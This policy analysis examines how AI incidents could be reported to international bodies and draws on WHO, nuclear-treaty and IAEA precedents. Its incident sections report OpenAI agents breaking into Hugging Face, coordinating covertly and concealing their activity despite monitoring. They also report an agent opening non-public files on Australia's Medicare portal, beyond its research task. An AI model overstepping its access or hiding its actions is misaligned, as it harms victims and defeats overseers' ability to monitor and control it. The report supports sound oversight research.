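The last column shows whether a national body can stop or delay a report before the recipient considers it.

| Recipient | Who may file | What it can do | Does a state stand in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Nobody has a formal right to; the Panel may consult experts informally | Assess research and publish reports or briefs | No, but there is no public intake |
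| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Participants can speak, but not file a case | Discuss policy and publish a summary | No, but it does not examine cases |
| UN special rapporteurs | Anyone, normally with the victim's consent | Write to governments and companies, and publish the letters | No |
| UN treaty bodies | Victims or their representatives, against a state that accepts complaints | Decide whether the state violated a treaty and recommend remedies | Partly, because domestic remedies normally come first |
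| OECD national contact points | Individuals, unions and civil society groups | Mediate with a company and publish a statement | Yes, because the contact point is a government office |
| International network of institutes | Member institutes | Compare methods and test models together | Yes |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | Warn or reassure the other side, once the channel is working | Yes |
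| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies and other AI developers | Publish their accounts of their own practices | No, but outsiders cannot file |

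## What the routes did in three recent incidents

Three AI incidents became public in 2026 in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and people used the chatbot Grok to make huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. No outsider appears to have formally reported any of them to an international body. The dates help show whether such a report would have changed anything.

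### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of these agents when they broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared* and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* give dates for the events of the first ten days.

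| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| Within days | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says an autonomous AI agent system carried it out |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its own models were responsible |
| August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups publish their reviews |
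| 9 September | A US Senate subcommittee asks OpenAI for records |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel publishes its brief |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, so no national authority could have filtered the news. If the company had also written to the UN, officials would have learned little more than any newspaper reader. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but apparently not whose they were. Only OpenAI could confirm that the agents were its own, and it did not do so until eight days after the break-in ended.

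The weeks before the break-in are harder to judge. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the agents began misbehaving in OpenAI's training and tests in May. In his letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting rogue behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. If he is right, an employee might have been able to warn someone before the agents reached another company.

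That employee could have tried the European AI Office's whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports. But OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a research model it used only internally, and the EU's rules mostly cover models that companies offer on the European market. California's SB 53 fits a little better, because it covers internal use and some kinds of deception by a model, but California would have kept the report confidential.

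Outsiders learned most of the detail in August. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes a review of what had happened inside OpenAI by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The reviewers found that agents meant to work separately had coordinated and that some had tried to conceal their activity. dpa-AFX reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined.

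The two groups could analyse the events independently, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation to see its internal records. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and sent it 16 questions to answer by 1 October. An international body with no power to demand records would have been limited to what OpenAI agreed to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models pursued strategies their developers did not intend. The label affects who hears about an incident, because a company normally discusses a security breach with the victim and its technical staff, while misaligned agents concern every government whose systems they might reach.

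### What the UN panel did with the evidence

The UN panel published its brief ten weeks after the break-in ended. The brief relied on OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, which appeared only in August, so the panel could hardly have published it much sooner. The panel released an "advance unedited version" in time for the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders.

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The Panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It defines loss of control as people being unable to dependably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down.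 It does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen.

The Panel makes a good argument for sharing incident reports internationally but doesn't recommend a way to do it. It notes that AI failures can spread between countries, and that no single company or government sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity as options for governments. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, singles out incident reporting and other practices, but cautions that they may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

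Her caution is reasonable, because a better route for reports doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, but some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes the Panel's finding that monitoring and response were among the safeguards that failed.

Tucker and colleagues agree that a detailed account of such an incident is valuable, but they think the Panel dwells on the agents' supposed motives and pays too little attention to the company that built and tested them. They would rather governments relied on corporate liability, so that companies pay for the harm they cause. The Panel discusses liability, but says that applying it to advanced AI raises difficult questions about what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care.

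This disagreement matters for designing a direct route because a body that depends on a developer's records may also accept the developer's explanation of them. Reports from victims and other outsiders would give it another account to compare, as Hugging Face's disclosures did here.

### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

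The timing is unusually well documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of government correspondence in November, after a senator asked for it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to reconstruct who knew what. Some reports date the breach to 18 June instead of 19 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States.

| Period (2026) | Who knew | Days |
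|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Apparently nobody | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI, then staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and cybersecurity officials | 9 |
| 19 to 24 September | Also the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 5 |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company may have known slightly earlier. The public learned of it 43 days after that date. OpenAI accounts for 29 days of the delay, or about two-thirds, and the government for the other 14.

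OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They therefore wrote to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. About a week earlier, Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the government still had no formal notice of the breach.

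OpenAI sent its email to the same inbox a researcher with no connections would have used, so the response suggests how an outsider's report might fare. Services Australia's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. The AI Safety Institute, which many people would expect to receive such a report, was among the last to hear. An unknown researcher might have waited longer without the briefing and supporting evidence that OpenAI could offer.

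Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

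Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had started monitoring models in real time during training, and that in the week before the hearing it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that better monitoring and notifying early can remove most of the delay without a new international channel.

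The law had given OpenAI little reason to hurry. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, including compulsory reporting of harm caused by AI within a set time, though the deadline is not yet clear. Copying the European or Californian definitions would probably not be enough, because a breach that injured nobody and exposed only general statistics would fall below both thresholds.

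No outsider could have reported this incident through a direct route, because none knew about it. An OpenAI employee could have done so during the 29 days before the email, if the route accepted reports about minor breaches and passed them to the country concerned. The EU's whistleblower tool might have accepted such a report, but the AI Office has no clear responsibility for warning the Australian government.

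The breach reached an international forum on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it in his address to the UN General Assembly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). Three days earlier, the UN panel had published its brief on Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least 40 days, but neither the company nor the government had announced it. The panel was looking for patterns in how agents behave, probably without knowing about this second case from the same company.

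Each of the 100 or more organisations knew about its own incident, while OpenAI had the whole list. If even a fraction of those organisations had sent a short notice to the same international body, its staff could have seen that the incidents were related before OpenAI published.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Outsiders had far better evidence about Grok, because much of the harm happened in public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to make them look undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results on X, where anyone could see and count them.

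AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, collected about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Gomez and colleagues also credit the group with the peak estimate of about 6,700 images an hour, but press reports at the time attributed that figure to Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher.

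AI Forensics published its findings in early January, and news organisations around the world reported them. Authorities acted separately and mostly under laws on online platforms, obscenity or child protection:

- On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to respond, and prosecutors in Paris widened an existing investigation of the platform.
- On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January.
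- On 10 and 11 January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.
- On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and California's attorney general followed two days later.

It is hard to tell how much AI Forensics influenced any of these decisions. India and France acted so early that victims' complaints and the first press reports probably influenced them more. The authorities that acted later had several outside counts to draw on.

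The Commission's response comes closest to a working direct route. It supervises X directly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it could act without a referral from a national regulator. About two weeks after the surge began, it ordered X to preserve evidence. An outsider with similar evidence could now also complain to the AI Office and, from 2 December 2026, cite the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate such images.

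An international channel might have saved a few days, which matters when software is producing thousands of images an hour. The larger benefit would have been to people in countries where no authority acted. X announced in mid-January that it would block some of these requests only in places where the images were illegal, so a woman's protection depended partly on where the person making the request lived. An international body could not have ordered X to apply the block everywhere, but it could have published one assessment for governments that lacked the staff to make their own.

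The case also suggests that such a body should look for patterns of harm across a population. Gomez and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to say whether a particular person would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot. For harms that continue across a large population, they propose watching for an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Outside researchers can supply that kind of evidence when the output is public, but they would have had much more trouble counting images that users made privately and never posted.

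### Was the developer the bottleneck?

It is mostly right to say that the developer caused the delay in the first two incidents, and that the third was a cross-border harm that outsiders could see for themselves. OpenAI held the decisive evidence about both Hugging Face and Medicare, and no national authority suppressed either incident. But the Australian government took two weeks to make the Medicare breach public, and it had no law requiring OpenAI to report sooner.

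The developer also mattered in the Grok case. Outsiders could document the images, but xAI, the company behind Grok, could have stopped producing them on the first day. The evidence was already public, and the delay was in getting xAI to act on it. The company restricted the feature on X to paying users on 9 January and announced wider limits on 14 January, after several governments had intervened.

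Three cases can't show how often national authorities suppress incident reports. Even if they suppressed one in five, three incidents chosen at random would include no suppressed ones about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). These three also weren't chosen at random. They are well documented because they became public, so an incident that a government had successfully hidden could not be among them.

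The first two incidents also involve the same developer, OpenAI, which found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted it to review old tests. Much of the evidence about both comes from OpenAI. All three incidents caused an outcry in countries with a free press, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a ministry in a more repressive country misused an AI system.

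For incidents inside a company, the most promising reporters are employees and the organisations affected by the company's agents. A hospital or statistics office that receives an email like the one OpenAI sent to Services Australia has first-hand evidence and usually doesn't need to hide its identity. It could forward the email to an international body the same day, if that body had an address for such reports.

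## How the World Health Organization uses unofficial reports

The World Health Organization (WHO) takes reports of disease outbreaks from almost anyone. Its staff read emails from aid groups, posts on a mailing list for specialists and news stories from around the world, and the law allows them to follow up a report even if the government concerned has told them nothing. This is probably the most developed route in any field for reporting directly to an international body. But the WHO must still ask the government to check a report before acting on it.

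### What SARS changed

For decades, the WHO depended on governments to tell it about outbreaks. The binding rules, the International Health Regulations, covered six diseases in 1969 and later only cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Governments had no legal duty to report other diseases, and those worried about trade or tourism had a reason to keep quiet.

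The WHO started using unofficial reports before the law changed. In 1997, it set up its own system for detecting outbreaks (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, *Global public health intelligence*, 2023). Staff followed up rumours and asked governments about them informally. Member states had called for new rules in 1995, but negotiations moved slowly until SARS.

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. It wasn't one of the three listed diseases. That month, a Canadian news-scanning system picked up a Chinese-language report of unusual flu in the province, but translated very little of it into English. On 10 February 2003, a subscriber to the mailing list ProMED asked whether anyone else had heard that hospitals in Guangzhou were closing and people were dying. China reported 305 cases and five deaths to the WHO the next day,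 almost three months after the first known case. Later that month, an infected doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, and it eventually killed 774 people worldwide.

In May 2003, the WHO's member states asked it to take unofficial reports into account. They wrote that power into the revised International Health Regulations, which were adopted in 2005 and took effect in June 2007. The new rules cover any event that could become an international health emergency, whatever its cause. The WHO had already been collecting and checking rumours for ten years when the rules took effect, so a body that wants to do the same for AI may not need to wait for a treaty.

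### The rules step by step

Suppose a medical charity reports a cluster of deaths from an unknown fever, and the government of the country has said nothing. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text that has been in force since September 2025. Under Articles 9 to 11, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The WHO may take the charity's report into account. If it does, it must assess the report by established epidemiological principles and tell the government about the event.
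2. It asks the government to verify the report. The government has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and the same 24 hours to send whatever public health information it has.
3. If the event could become an international emergency, the WHO must offer to help the government assess it, which can include experts on the ground.
4. If the government turns down the offer and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. It has to take the government's views into account, but doesn't need its consent.
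5. The WHO sends all states, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. It must first consult the government about its plan to do so.

The WHO only has to "attempt to obtain" verification before it acts, so a government can't block a report by ignoring it. But the charity has no right to a review or a reply, because the WHO "may" take its report into account but doesn't have to.

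The WHO does not guarantee confidentiality to people who send it reports. Under Article 9, it must make the information it receives available to states, and may keep a source confidential "only where it is duly justified". A nurse who could lose her job would presumably qualify, but the WHO decides. She could reduce the risk by asking for confidentiality in her first message, or by letting an international charity report under its own name.

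The 24-hour deadline is also weak, because the Regulations set no penalty for missing it and a government with little information ready can comply by sending little. The power to share information in step 4 depends on the government refusing help, and there is no deadline for accepting or refusing. A government could therefore reply on time with almost no information, then spend weeks considering the offer of help.

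Under Article 11, the WHO can share unofficial reports more freely than official ones. When a government reports an event, the WHO generally can't pass the details to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few similar conditions. This restriction encourages governments to be candid. It doesn't cover reports from unofficial sources, such as the charity's. Once the WHO has shared official information with states, it may also publish it if the event is already public knowledge, for example through press coverage, and people need an authoritative account.

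Another state can also report the outbreak. Under Article 9, governments should tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find evidence of a danger from abroad, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods.

Member states amended the Regulations in 2024 but left Article 9 unchanged. Under the amended Article 10, the WHO "should", rather than "may", share information after a refusal, which is firmer but still not a duty. States made the same change to Article 8, so governments "should" now keep the WHO informed about events they can't yet assess. Member states also created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but rejected a proposal for an alert that would come before an emergency.

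The new text took effect in September 2025 for 182 of 196 states, according to the WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. Eleven states, including Brazil and the United States, had rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The older wording, "may," still applies to states that maintain their rejection.

### How the WHO finds and sorts reports

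ProMED, the mailing list that carried the question about Guangzhou, belongs to the non-profit International Society for Infectious Diseases. Subscribers have sent it reports since 1994, and specialists review and comment on them before posting them. The Canadian system that picked up the flu story is the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada's government developed with the WHO in the late 1990s. Its software searches the news in several languages, and analysts read the results. GPHIN's alerts stopped in 2019 under new approval rules in Canada and resumed only in 2020, after the pandemic had begun. A detection system that depends on one government can therefore fail for administrative reasons unrelated to disease.

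The WHO's main tool today is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which it has developed with partners since 2017. EIOS gathers news, social media posts, official websites and material from expert groups, and uses language software to help analysts find relevant items. When the WHO launched a second version with more AI features in October 2025, it reported that more than 110 member states and about 30 organisations were using EIOS.

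EIOS resembles the OECD's monitor of AI news, except that people assess what the software finds and can then ask a government about it. The WHO also receives reports through dedicated email accounts, including field reports from local and international charities, so an outsider doesn't need press coverage to reach it.

According to Hamblion and colleagues, who work for the WHO, analysts then compare a report with other accounts and with past patterns in the area, and ask specialists about anything unusual. They can discard the report, watch the situation for up to two weeks, or treat it as a "signal" and ask for verification. A signal becomes an "event" once someone has confirmed it.

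In one example, an analyst reads a news story about deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in a northern province. She suspects cholera, finds that the disease is rare there and sends the story to the WHO's office in the country. The office talks to the health ministry and confirms the report the next day. Over the following two or three days, staff assess the risk and decide to warn other governments on a closed website, the Event Information Site. When cases keep rising, they also publish a notice in *Disease Outbreak News*, which anyone can read.

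The WHO doesn't depend entirely on the national government to confirm a report. It is present in 147 countries, territories and areas, and it can also ask other UN agencies and local partners. Hamblion and colleagues say it can verify signals and report on events while a government's official answer is still pending.

Sorting unofficial reports takes the WHO far more work than receiving them. Two sets of WHO slides give monthly figures, one in *Health Emergency Information and Risk Assessment* (2018) and the other from several years later.

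| Stage | Per month, 2018 slides | Per month, later slides |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information collected | 500,000 | 9 million |
| Signals screened | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Kept for a closer look | 300 events investigated | About 1,000 relevant signals |
| Final stage | 10 risk assessments | 40 events highlighted, 35 verified |

In the later figures, the WHO verifies about one event for every 257,000 items it collects. The columns don't measure growth very well because the stages differ and the WHO doesn't always count signals in the same way. For example, its *Rapidly detecting and responding to health emergencies* page gives 7,000 signals a month.

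Some reports remain unsubstantiated even after this sorting. In Africa, the Americas and Europe, the WHO (2020) recorded 484 events in 2018, and official verification substantiated 341 of them, or 70%. Some of the other 143 may have been real but unconfirmed. The total also includes events reported by governments, so it doesn't give an error rate for outsiders' reports.

The WHO now publishes weekly summaries of this work in the *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). The signals it selected for one week in June included measles, cholera, contaminated infant formula and a missing radioactive source in the Americas. Outsiders can see from such summaries that somebody is reading reports, although senders can't learn from them what happened to their own.

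### How much time unofficial sources save

According to a 2001 article by WHO staff, unofficial sources were the first to identify 65% of the outbreaks the WHO recognised. This figure is widely repeated, but later research found a smaller share.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) examined 398 outbreaks from *Disease Outbreak News* between 1996 and 2009, using ProMED's archive to find out who first made each one public. There was enough information to analyse 266 of them. Nongovernmental sources were first in 103 of these (39%), and governments in the other 163.

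Outbreaks first reported by a nongovernmental source became public a median of 23 days after they began, compared with 33 days for those first reported by governments, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. After adjusting for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, Mondor and colleagues estimated that delays were 5% shorter with nongovernmental sources, with a margin of error from 23% shorter to 18% longer. They think the study was too small to detect a real effect, which is possible, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The study also compares different outbreaks, so it can't show how much sooner unofficial sources reported a given outbreak than governments did.

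For *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (2015), Bahk, Scales and colleagues collected 170 first official reports of outbreaks from June to December 2012 and searched for unofficial reports of the same outbreaks, mainly in news services and on ProMED. They found a match for 111. The unofficial report came first in 70% of these pairs, but official reports lagged by a median of only 1.26 days. In 61% of pairs, both reports contained the same information. Where the official report contained more information, it came almost a week later, so governments may have spent some of that time confirming cases.

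A delay of a few days matters more when the harm is growing faster. If cases double every week, a ten-day delay means about 2.7 times as many cases (2^(10/7)), while a delay of 1.26 days means about 13% more. An AI product can reach people much faster than that, as Grok's images did.

Bahk and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 16, 10 and 4 days and conclude that governments are catching up. They may well be right, and Mondor and colleagues also found that governments' delays fell by about 6% a year. But the earlier estimates aren't directly comparable, because the studies measured different things. The 16 days, for instance, ran from the first unofficial report to the WHO's own notice, not to the first communication from a government.

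In *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) assessed their agency's use of EIOS from June to October 2023. The agency identified 425 events in 99,945 articles and found eight of them an average of 20 days before the WHO listed them. The WHO may already have known about some of those eight, since its staff use the same system and don't list everything they are checking.

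These studies can't show how often unofficial sources expose an outbreak that a government would have hidden permanently. Mondor and colleagues started from outbreaks the WHO had published, and Bahk and colleagues from ones that officials had reported, so neither sample could include an outbreak that no official source ever acknowledged. Unofficial sources also miss outbreaks that governments disclose. Bahk and colleagues found no unofficial report for 59 of their 170 outbreaks, or about a third.

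### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The first weeks of COVID-19 tested the revised rules on exactly the kind of event they were written for.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice leaks online, and ProMED picks it up |
| 31 December | WHO staff see the reports |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for verification |
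| 3 January | China confirms the cases to the WHO |
| 5 January | The WHO informs all states and publishes its first notice |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22 January | The WHO's emergency committee meets and is divided |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |

Detection worked well, in that the WHO knew about the cluster within about a day of the leak, although the "unofficial" report was an official document that somebody had passed on. China took two days to answer, twice as long as the Regulations allow. Only four days passed between the leak and China's confirmation, but another 27 passed before the WHO declared an emergency.

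During those 27 days, the WHO mainly lacked detail. Ravelo (2021) writes in *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* that the emergency committee split on 22 January because it had limited information about how severe the disease was and how easily it spread. Chinese hospitals and laboratories held most of that information. ProMED could reveal that the cluster existed, but its subscribers couldn't trace the patients' contacts.

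People disagree about whom to blame, but many critics point to the Chinese authorities. Ravelo notes that more than a week of the outbreak's early days passed before China confirmed it to the WHO. Police in Wuhan also reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues in a private chat. If the critics are right, protecting doctors who speak up would matter more than giving the WHO new powers.

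The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis at the request of the WHO's member states, put more weight on slow international procedures. It concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, eight days earlier than it did. It also wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval.

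A separate committee that reviewed the Regulations was more cautious. It would let the WHO share unverified information if the risk was significant, the information was already public and the government hadn't responded. The committee opposed a new intermediate alert, partly because the alert wouldn't make countries follow the WHO's advice. Many governments did little in February even though the WHO had already declared an emergency, which supports that concern.

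Publishing without permission would probably have saved only a few days in this case, because the notice was already online and the WHO issued its own on 5 January. The 17 days between China's first confirmation and its announcement that the virus spread between people probably mattered more. Neither proposal would have forced China to release its data. The review committee's rule would barely have applied, because China did respond. Like the amended Article 10, it works better against a government that refuses outright than against one that cooperates slowly.

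### When outsiders miss it too

In 2026, an Ebola outbreak in central Africa went unrecognised by almost everyone for "a couple of months" before laboratories identified the virus on 15 May, according to Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*. Local authorities had tested for a different strain and got false negatives, and many of the symptoms looked like malaria. The remote location, armed conflict and weak hospitals delayed detection further, according to Nigeria Health Watch in *The Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Shows Why Preparedness Cannot Wait*.

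The WHO declared an emergency on 16 May, one day after the virus was identified. Experts later used social media posts to reconstruct how it had spread, so some signs may have been online before anyone understood them. By mid-November, the WHO's *Alert and response* page listed 11,228 confirmed cases, including 5,475 deaths.

Accepting reports from anyone couldn't have solved this problem, because people only report what they recognise. Harm from a chatbot can be just as hard to tell apart from more familiar troubles. For example, a school counsellor who sees a distressed teenager may never ask whether the teenager has been talking to a chatbot.

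### What carries over to AI incidents

The most useful feature to copy is that the WHO receives a report before it contacts the government, so the government can dispute the report but can't block it. The WHO does this without the power to fine a state or enter a laboratory uninvited, and a UN body for AI could do the same. States would have to accept a duty to answer its questions, though, and the deadline for answering may need to differ from the WHO's 24 hours.

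The WHO's two ways of issuing warnings would also work for AI incidents. A closed site for governments would suit a security flaw that a company hasn't fixed yet, while the companion chatbot would call for a public bulletin, since parents need to know about it.

The WHO's verification process would be harder to copy for AI incidents. A laboratory in one country can test a blood sample from another, and two competent laboratories should normally agree. Tests can fail, as one did in the Ebola outbreak, but scientists can retest a stored sample with a better test. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and its developer can change it overnight. Unless the developer or whoever reported the incident has kept records, investigators may have nothing to retest.

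An outbreak also has a location, so the WHO knows which government to ask. The chatbot's victims are in Brazil, while the company and its logs are in California. Brazil could confirm that a teenager went to hospital, but probably not why the model answered as it did. The United States might be able to obtain the logs, but no one was hurt on its territory. The closest rule in the Regulations covers dangers from abroad, and Brazil could use it to report the chatbot much as it would report contaminated goods. However, the procedure in Articles 9 to 11 gives the WHO no power to question the company.

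No AI body has anything like the WHO's local offices, so such a body would have to rely on universities, charities and national institutes to check claims locally. Some of these would face pressure from the governments or companies the claims are about.

An AI body would find it easier to check reports about publicly available products than the WHO does to check reports of outbreaks, because its staff could test a public chatbot from Geneva, while WHO staff there could not examine patients in Wuhan. It would not have this advantage with a welfare ministry's internal system or a model that a company hasn't released. The evidence would be as inaccessible as the hospital records were to the WHO in January 2020.

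The WHO's confidentiality rule would be a poor model for AI incident reporting. Much of the WHO's unofficial information comes from newspapers and public websites, and naming those sources does little damage. The best evidence about AI incidents will often come from an employee or a contractor, and only a handful of people may have had access to it.

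## What nuclear and environmental treaties show about access for outsiders

The WHO can use a report from almost anyone, but many other international bodies restrict outsiders more. Under the main treaty on nuclear accidents, only governments send warnings. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons, it can use information from any source. Two environmental agreements let members of the public file complaints directly, though governments take over later. All four arrangements have run for more than twenty years, long enough to see where outsiders' reports stall.

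### Nuclear accidents, where only states give warning

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other Scandinavian stations were also recording high radiation, and the wind direction suggested it came from the Soviet Union. The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined whether AI disasters might lead to treaties, writes that Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure. Moscow did not disclose the full extent of the accident until a meeting with the UN and the IAEA on 25 August.

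Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident without Soviet permission because the fallout crossed its border. AI incidents often leave no comparable evidence for other countries to find. When OpenAI's agent opened files on Australia's Medicare portal, Australian officials noticed nothing for almost three months.

Governments responded to Chernobyl with the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. A state that has an accident must notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the accident's time, location and type. According to the IAEA, states adopted the text in September 1986 and it took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three of them had agreed to be bound. The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the IAEA, which already had staff who could draft a treaty and the Soviet Union as a member. No AI body today has comparable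 staff and membership.

The duty to notify is binding, but the convention leaves a good deal to the state that had the accident:

- It applies only if a release crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The text gives no radiation level, so the state makes the first judgement.
- "Forthwith" has no number of hours attached, and a state need only pass on the information it has at the time.
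- States may report accidents with nuclear weapons, but don't have to.
- There is no penalty for silence.

The convention also gives outsiders no role. A plant engineer or a university laboratory can write to the IAEA, but their letter does not count as a notification and does not oblige the state to answer.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, in amounts too small to endanger health there. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none said it did. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The scientists had good measurements from many countries, but nobody had the right under the convention to visit the plant and check.

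### How the IAEA used a tip about Iran

International nuclear inspectors can use information from outside a government when checking whether a country is hiding nuclear material. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors verify it, a system known as safeguards. For years, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors could also look for undeclared material and follow up information from other sources. The agency now studies satellite images, trade data, scientific papers, news reports and intelligence that governments pass on.

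On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The group gave the right location for Natanz but was partly wrong in describing it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Iran was building a plant there to enrich uranium, which can produce material for reactors or bombs.

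The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about both sites that September. He hoped to visit in October, but Iran put him off until February 2003. At Natanz, he saw centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By June, the agency had reported to its board that Iran had failed to declare uranium it imported in 1991. Inspectors also wanted to take swabs at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused at first, then allowed it in August after substantial building work there. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with nuclear material. The board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006.

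A press conference could start this process only because Iran had accepted inspections in an agreement in force since 1974. Iran's arrangement with the IAEA required design details only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach in itself. Inspectors found the breaches because they could ask for records, take samples and compare them with Iran's explanations. Without those rights, the IAEA would have had only the government's denial to set against its enemies' allegation.

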